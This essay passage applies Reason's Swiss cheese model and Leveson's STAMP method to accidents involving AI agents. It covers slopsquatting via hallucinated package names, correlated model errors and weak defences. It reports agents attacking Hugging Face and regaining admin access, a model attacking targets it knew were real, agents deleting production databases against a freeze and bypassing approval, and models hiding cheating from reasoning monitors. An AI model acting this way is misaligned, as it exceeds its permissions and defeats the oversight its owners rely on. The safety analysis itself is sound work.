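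This criticism weakens the distinction itself, at least for sorting single changes. One remedy is to examine the state of the system at intervals, as well as each change. A monthly record of the gap between the two jobs would have shown 60, 45, 30, 15 and 0 minutes before the first overlap became possible, but somebody would have had to know that the gap was worth recording. The software company that doubled its output had a similar problem, since probably no single change marks the point where human review became too thin.

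### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses its understanding of the process, called the process model, to decide what to do. An accident happens when the whole system leaves its safe limits, which is possible even if every part works as designed.

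*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA, the hazard analysis that goes with this model, to systems containing AI. The analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe intervention: one that is missing when needed, one that creates a hazard, one that comes at the wrong time, and one that lasts too long or stops too soon. They then ask why each might occur.

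Their worked example is an invented agent that reads chat messages for an intelligence agency and reports possible bomb plots. Human overseers check samples of both the messages it reports and those it does not. Things could go wrong without any part of this system breaking. An overseer might miscalculate the agent's error rate and adjust it the wrong way. Adding one keyword to its instructions might change how it treats unrelated messages. The agency might come to depend on the agent so heavily that nobody withdraws it when it performs badly.

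The example shows that the method produces plausible hazards, but the team did not compare it with other methods and does not claim it is the best. They also considered only human controllers overseeing a system already in operation, and left out layers of management and interactions between agents.

Leveson's method is closer to Reason's than the dispute suggests. Barrett and colleagues summarise her view that control often degrades when a long period without accidents makes an organisation complacent, or when its understanding of a process becomes outdated. The system then contains several vulnerabilities, which some event will often set off eventually. She thinks it a mistake to deal only with that event. Reason makes similar points in different terms. He calls the vulnerabilities latent conditions and the event a trigger, and his complaint about tokenism is also a complaint about dealing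 only with the event. Hopkins calls the two approaches very similar. Larouzee and Le Coze suspect that some of the criticism reflects competition for reputations and consulting work, in which Reason also took part as co-director of a consultancy. Leveson does put more emphasis on feedback and on change over time, which is where the distinction between active failures and latent conditions is weakest.

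### One case analysed both ways

The weeks around the attack on Hugging Face include events for each method to explain. OpenAI's handling of its agents included all four kinds of unsafe intervention.

| Unsafe intervention | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | On 27 June, responders advised that there was no need to stop the run that was using the message board |
| Creates a hazard | Many agents received the same credential for a service that could reach the internet |
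| Too late | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, almost six weeks after a team had seen the agents' notes |
| Stopped too soon | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day |

The fit is weak evidence for the method, since almost any bad response to a problem is missing, harmful, badly timed or the wrong length. The method is more useful for examining what OpenAI's staff believed. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or its importance, and they treated the problem as a set of open routes. An analyst would then ask what report should have reached them in May, and from whom.

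Reason's distinction works badly for this part. The sorting questions are about what a change left behind, and the advice of 27 June changed nothing. It did no immediate harm and created no new weakness, but it allowed an existing one to continue for another week. This is a serious gap for agents that monitor other agents, because their most common decision may be to let something continue.

The control analysis also has gaps. OpenAI did not control the credentials exposed on the internet or the flaws in Hugging Face's software, so an analyst who modeled only OpenAI's system would leave them out. A list of latent conditions would include them regardless of who was responsible. Barrett's version of the method excludes interactions between agents, so it would also leave out the message board, although Leveson's general approach does not require this exclusion.

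The larger gap concerns what remains after an attack. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used material that earlier agents had left behind. Someone analysing the later agents' evaluation could find its overseers, monitoring and rules in good order and still miss the danger, unless they searched the storage that those agents could read.

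## Which of the model's assumptions fail for AI agents?

The agents that left administrator access in OpenAI's shared storage were at the front line, whereas Reason expected most latent conditions to start elsewhere. He based his model on plants, ships and aircraft run by people, so it rests on assumptions about those people and their organisations. At least seven of these assumptions fit AI agents badly. For some, a small adjustment to the model is enough, but for others, the advice based on the assumption is wrong.

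### Latent conditions come from people far from the controls

In 1990 Reason assumed that latent conditions come mainly from the mistakes of senior decision makers. By 2000 he named designers, builders, procedure writers and top management as the sources. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, call this group the "blunt end" of a system and include technology suppliers in it. In medicine it also includes regulators, hospital administrators and insurance companies.

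An agent can do the work of both the sharp end and the blunt end in one session. In the online shop, the agent acted as an operator when it deleted the table, as a designer when it chose a six-hour limit, and as a procedure writer when it told staff to ignore the alarm.

Reason partly allowed for this by counting maintenance staff among the likely sources of latent conditions. He also accepted that people at every level bring weaknesses to work, such as ignorance of the system. An agent with write access is like a maintenance worker who can also rewrite the maintenance manual, so the assumption is weaker for agents but does not fail completely.

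Reason's model assumes that the effects of a decision travel down from executives, through departments and working conditions, to an unsafe act. This assumption is harder to apply to AI agents. The shop's agent was at the bottom of that chain, yet its runbook entry became a working condition for the person on call. An investigator who traced the ignored alarm back to the runbook might expect to find a manager's decision behind the entry, but would find that the agent, another front-line worker, had written it.

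Decisions made far from the point of failure still matter. A manager gave the agent access to the whole database, and a flaw from training can appear wherever customers use the model. But rank is a poor guide to who can create the worst latent conditions. In a company of people, a director's decision usually affects more of the company than a clerk's. An agent has no rank, and what it can affect depends on its credentials. A list of what each credential can change would therefore be a better place to start looking for latent conditions than an organisation chart.

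### Workers make different mistakes

Reason noted in 2000 that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people, and he never claimed that workers err independently. But he expected unsafe acts to vary almost without limit, so he thought it futile to address them one by one.

Copies of one AI model vary much less than people do. The best evidence concerns software packages, which programmers install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found 205,474 different invented names. They then repeated 500 of the requests that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

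An invented package name in installation instructions is a latent condition. At first, anyone who follows the instructions gets an error message. But anybody can register the name and publish malicious code under it, and the instructions will then install that code. This attack is known as slopsquatting.

Different models also invent the same package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same requests to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 names are less than 5% of the total, but by Churilov's counts they account for 42% of the mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363).

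Most invented names are not shared so widely. On average, only about 22% of the names invented by a pair of models were invented by both. The test also used single answers, whereas an agent can look up a name before installing it. That check works only until an attacker registers the name.

Copies of a single model are closer still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the errors of ten copies answering yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that n equally correlated ones are worth is:

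n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten copies this gives 1.4. For a thousand it gives less than 1.5, because the result can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

How similar models look depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that measuring this similarity requires choosing what independence would look like and which models and questions to include. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, and compared this with the one third expected if models picked among three wrong answers at random. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who had never met would probably also agree more than a third of the time. A fair test of Reason's assumption would compare copies of a model with a group of human workers on the same tasks.

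Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that one flaw repeated across identical agents can cause correlated failures with no parallel in a human workforce. This is slightly too strong, since a misprinted manual can lead a whole workforce to make the same mistake. But the misprint is in the workers' surroundings, where James Reason looked for causes, while the flaw that identical agents share is in the agents themselves.

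Reason's distinction between types and tokens becomes more useful here, but his contempt for "tokenism" becomes less justified, because a list of tokens is worth having when they repeat. After Churilov reported an earlier list of more than 100 PyPI names, PyPI's security staff replied that their prohibited names and naming rules left 41 of them open to registration. Blocking exact names had therefore already removed most of this particular danger.

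### Nobody can change the worker

Reason based his approach to safety on the premise that "we cannot change the human condition", only the conditions in which people work. He criticised managers who relied on posters, discipline, blame and retraining to make individuals less fallible. Retraining a mechanic changes only that mechanic, and a colleague working in the same conditions may still make the same mistake.

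A developer can retrain a model and replace every copy of it. If Anthropic trained its models to stop as soon as a target looked real, this would protect even companies with poor defences. Reason's assumption therefore fails for the developer of a model, and much of his case against fixing the individual doesn't apply.

It is less clear how well retraining works. The best model in Spracklen and colleagues' 2024 test invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned, and the best in Churilov's 2026 test invented 3.63%. Among models with downloadable weights, the rate fell from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.8% for the one such model in the newer test. Two years of general development therefore improved the weaker models but did not lower the best rate. The two studies identified package names in somewhat different ways, and neither shows what a determined effort to remove this error would achieve.

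Spracklen and other colleagues have since used a targeted method, training models to unlearn invented package names by using the registry to tell real names from false ones. An attacker who registers an invented name first would defeat the method, because the name would then count as real. Retraining one developer's models also leaves other companies' models unchanged. Churilov thinks models share errors partly because they learn from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name.

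Updates can also introduce flaws. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several training changes, which "had looked beneficial individually", may together have caused the problem. If so, this was an organisational accident in Reason's sense, in which several reasonable decisions did harm only in combination. Because the update changed the model itself, the flaw reached users everywhere at about the same time.

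A smaller change can spread just as fast. In May 2025 someone changed the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok to make it answer a political question in a particular way, and it began bringing up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Some training fixes may weaken a defence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating on a task. Strong penalties of this kind can lead a model to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring that reasoning would then lose the evidence they relied on and see what looked like an improvement.

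Reason's advice applies almost unchanged to companies that use a model without developing it. They can alter permissions, instructions and checks, but they can't retrain the model. They may not even know which model they are using. Churilov requested DeepSeek's V3.2 model, but data returned with some responses listed a later model, V4 Flash, and he could not tell whether DeepSeek had switched models during the test. A company that has adjusted its checks to how one model behaves could end up using another without choosing to.

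Retraining also doesn't change work the agent has already done. Even if a new version of the shop's agent never granted needless rights, the copying job would still have the rights that the old version gave it. Retraining reduces the number of new latent conditions, but somebody still has to find the existing ones.

### Triggers arrive by chance

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes failure in the Swiss cheese model as random. Reason's own account gives more weight to organisational causes, but he treated the last step as largely a matter of luck. The tide at Zeebrugge, for example, affected the Herald of Free Enterprise by chance.

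An attacker chooses the trigger, so several defences together give less protection than they do against random hazards. Three independent defences that each fail once in 100 attempts let a random hazard through about once in a million. An attacker who can try them one at a time, and keep the access gained from each success, needs only about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in all. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make this possible because they stay usable until somebody disables them.

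Choosing a trigger can be cheap. Churilov estimates that collecting invented package names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160, and registering a name is free. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early experiment by Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". He published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so he probably reached fewer than 30,000 people.

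So far, attackers seem to have rarely exploited the package names that models invent. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malicious code. His list of the names that all the models invented was accidentally public for most of that time. In the main comparison, none of 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. The groups were so small that the test would have missed an increase in the registration rate from 1% to anything less than about 10%. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had used to distribute malware before the registries removed it.

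An agent can also look for triggers itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched another company for weaknesses to pass their test, although nobody had set them that goal in that form. Reason knew of operators who disabled a defence for what seemed a sensible purpose, as at Chernobyl, but they were not searching other organisations for weaknesses. An agent could also hide a defect on purpose and set it off later, which no estimate based on chance would cover.

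The model's probabilities therefore no longer hold, although its categories still apply. A low bow and a criminal registering a package name are both triggers. For an ordinary trigger, an organisation can judge a latent condition's importance by how often the event occurs, but for an attacker it has to consider how hard the weakness is to find and what somebody would gain by using it. Attacks may even be easier to foresee than ordinary triggers, because defenders can run the same search as the attacker, as Churilov did when he collected the names.

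### Several defences stand in the way

Reason assumed systems so well protected that the chance of a single isolated act getting through their defences was "vanishingly small". Cook makes the same assumption when he says catastrophe requires multiple failures. Nuclear plants and airlines spent decades adding those protections, but people have given agents access to systems that have few of them.

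In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business founder's production database despite a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report that it had acted "without permission". Ezell and colleagues mention a simpler accident, in which an agent with remote access to a person's computer changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

Defences built for people may also not apply to agents. Amazon's two-person approval requirement did not bind the Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's access.

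Private users often have the least protection. Reid and colleagues point out that people who run general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw at home approve their own use, with no risk department to question it. Reid and colleagues also consulted a selection of companies, which kept customer-facing agents on narrow tasks with strict limits. Reason's assumption fits those companies much better than it fits home users.

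The model can describe an undefended system, since Reason expected simple systems to need fewer latent conditions for an accident. At PocketOS, where one request could delete both the data and its backups, the lack of a separate backup can fairly be called a latent condition. But if every absent defence counts, an unprotected home computer has endless latent conditions, and counting them is meaningless.

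Reason's advice to concentrate on latent conditions fails for AI agents. He gave it to safety specialists because existing defences already stopped most isolated errors. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a month and makes a destructive mistake in one of them. With no defences, the owner suffers about one loss a month. Training that halves the agent's mistakes reduces this to one loss every two months. A single barrier that stops 99% of the mistakes, such as a delay before deletions take effect, reduces it to one loss every 100 months, or about eight years. Searching for latent conditions becomes worthwhile once such barriers exist, because until then there are no defences for these conditions to undermine.

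### People notice and recover

In Reason's account, people make errors but also catch them. He wrote in 2000 that high-reliability organisations regard human variability, meaning people's adjustments to changing events, as one of their most important safeguards. He borrowed the description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event", meaning that safety depends on constant small adjustments, which rarely attract attention when they succeed.

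If nobody notices these adjustments, an organisation cannot easily tell what it loses when it replaces the people who make them. Suppose a clerk at the online shop always glances at the total before sending out the invoices, and phones the night staff first if it looks low. No document mentions this habit. The company then gives the job to an agent with the instruction "send the invoices", and the agent does exactly that. Every part of the system works as designed, but nobody checks the total any more. The replacement has created a latent condition, which will be triggered the next time the copying job runs late at month-end.

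The company could discover the habit by watching the clerk work for a month or by asking what the clerk does when something looks wrong. A job description would not reveal it.

An agent can also notice that something is wrong, but this is a safeguard only if the agent then stops or tells somebody. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its targets as real and kept attacking them. Agents may also lack the information they need to notice a problem. The clerk can compare the new total with last month's from memory, but an agent that starts each session without a record of the previous one can't.

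Keeping a person in a supervising role recovers only part of the loss. In some of the high-autonomy incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, supervision lapsed while the system still seemed to work, and others involved actions that nobody could undo. Wang and colleagues also cite older research that found that people asked to check automated advice come to accept it without much scrutiny. Supervisors become less prepared to take over as the system performs better. Agents can also act too fast for a supervisor to step in, as in the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

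Adding an agent to a human check is very different from replacing the human. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an imperfect AI check can make a system much safer, because a language model does not get tired or grow used to bad practices over months of routine. A hazard gets through only if the person and the model both miss it. In a hypothetical case, a person alone misses 10 hazards in 100 and a model alone misses 30. Both will miss the same 3 in 100 on average if their errors are independent, but as many as 10 if the model tends to miss the hazards that the person misses.

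| Who checks | Hazards missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 10 |
| The person and the model, with unrelated errors | 3 |
| The model alone | 30 |
| The model, and a person who relies on it and now misses 40 | 12 |

In the last case, adding the model has made the system slightly worse than the person alone.

The benefit in the second row requires the model's errors to be unrelated to the person's, and *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* calls them "entirely distinct". This is doubtful, because some of the package names that every model invents probably come from informal names used in tutorials, and a reviewer who has read the same tutorials may well think the invented names look right.

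Reason's assumption holds while people remain involved and attentive, but it fails wherever an organisation removes them without first learning which problems they were catching.

### One organisation owns the defences

In Reason's model, the executives, departments and workers belong to one enterprise. He prefers to respond to a weakness with reform, which requires someone with the power to change the whole system. He also counts regulators and designers as sources of latent conditions, though, and Cook and Woods add suppliers and insurers. An airline can't redesign its aircraft, but it can usually control who flies them, how its pilots train and what checks they do before take-off.

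The user of an agent controls only some of the conditions that can lead to an accident. The PocketOS accident involved a model from Anthropic, an editor from Cursor, an interface from Railway and an access token obtained by PocketOS. Ezell and colleagues' categories also divide the causes among several parties. The model's developer is responsible for training, the builder of the software around the model for how it reaches its tools, and the customer and the tools' owners for the task and the access.

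If each necessary cause of an accident belongs to a different company, blame is easy to pass on, because each company can truthfully say that the accident would not have happened without the others. Reason's model explains the accident correctly but doesn't help decide who should pay or who should act first.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can impose rules on the agents. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, as on a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive setting, the organisation that deployed an agent can apply fewer of the necessary controls itself. Reason's model fits the first setting. Reid and colleagues found the other two less common when they consulted companies in mid-2026, and had not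 yet seen companies deliberately connect agents across several business functions.

They also argue that an identifiable person should be accountable for each agent, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. Dismissal and legal liability deter people but not agents, so the deterrent has to act on a person or company. This rule is sensible inside one organisation, but outsiders may not know whom to hold responsible. The people who lost their service in the Amazon outage had never used the agent that caused it, but they could complain to Amazon. A person whose data passes through four companies may not know that three of them exist.

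The invented package names show how thinly the power to repair a single latent condition can be spread.

| Party | What it can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train its own models to stop suggesting a name | The same name in other developers' models |
| Company using an agent | Let the agent install only approved packages | Every other company's agents |
| Registry | Refuse to let anyone register the name | Names in other registries |

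The registry is best placed to act, because refusing a name once protects users of every model. But it did not cause the error, and it first has to learn which names to refuse. Churilov tried to report his list in April 2026 and easily reached PyPI's security staff. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted reports from outsiders, and its support site sent him to a bug bounty programme unsuited to this kind of research. He gave the names to Socket, a security company, which judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names on the list.
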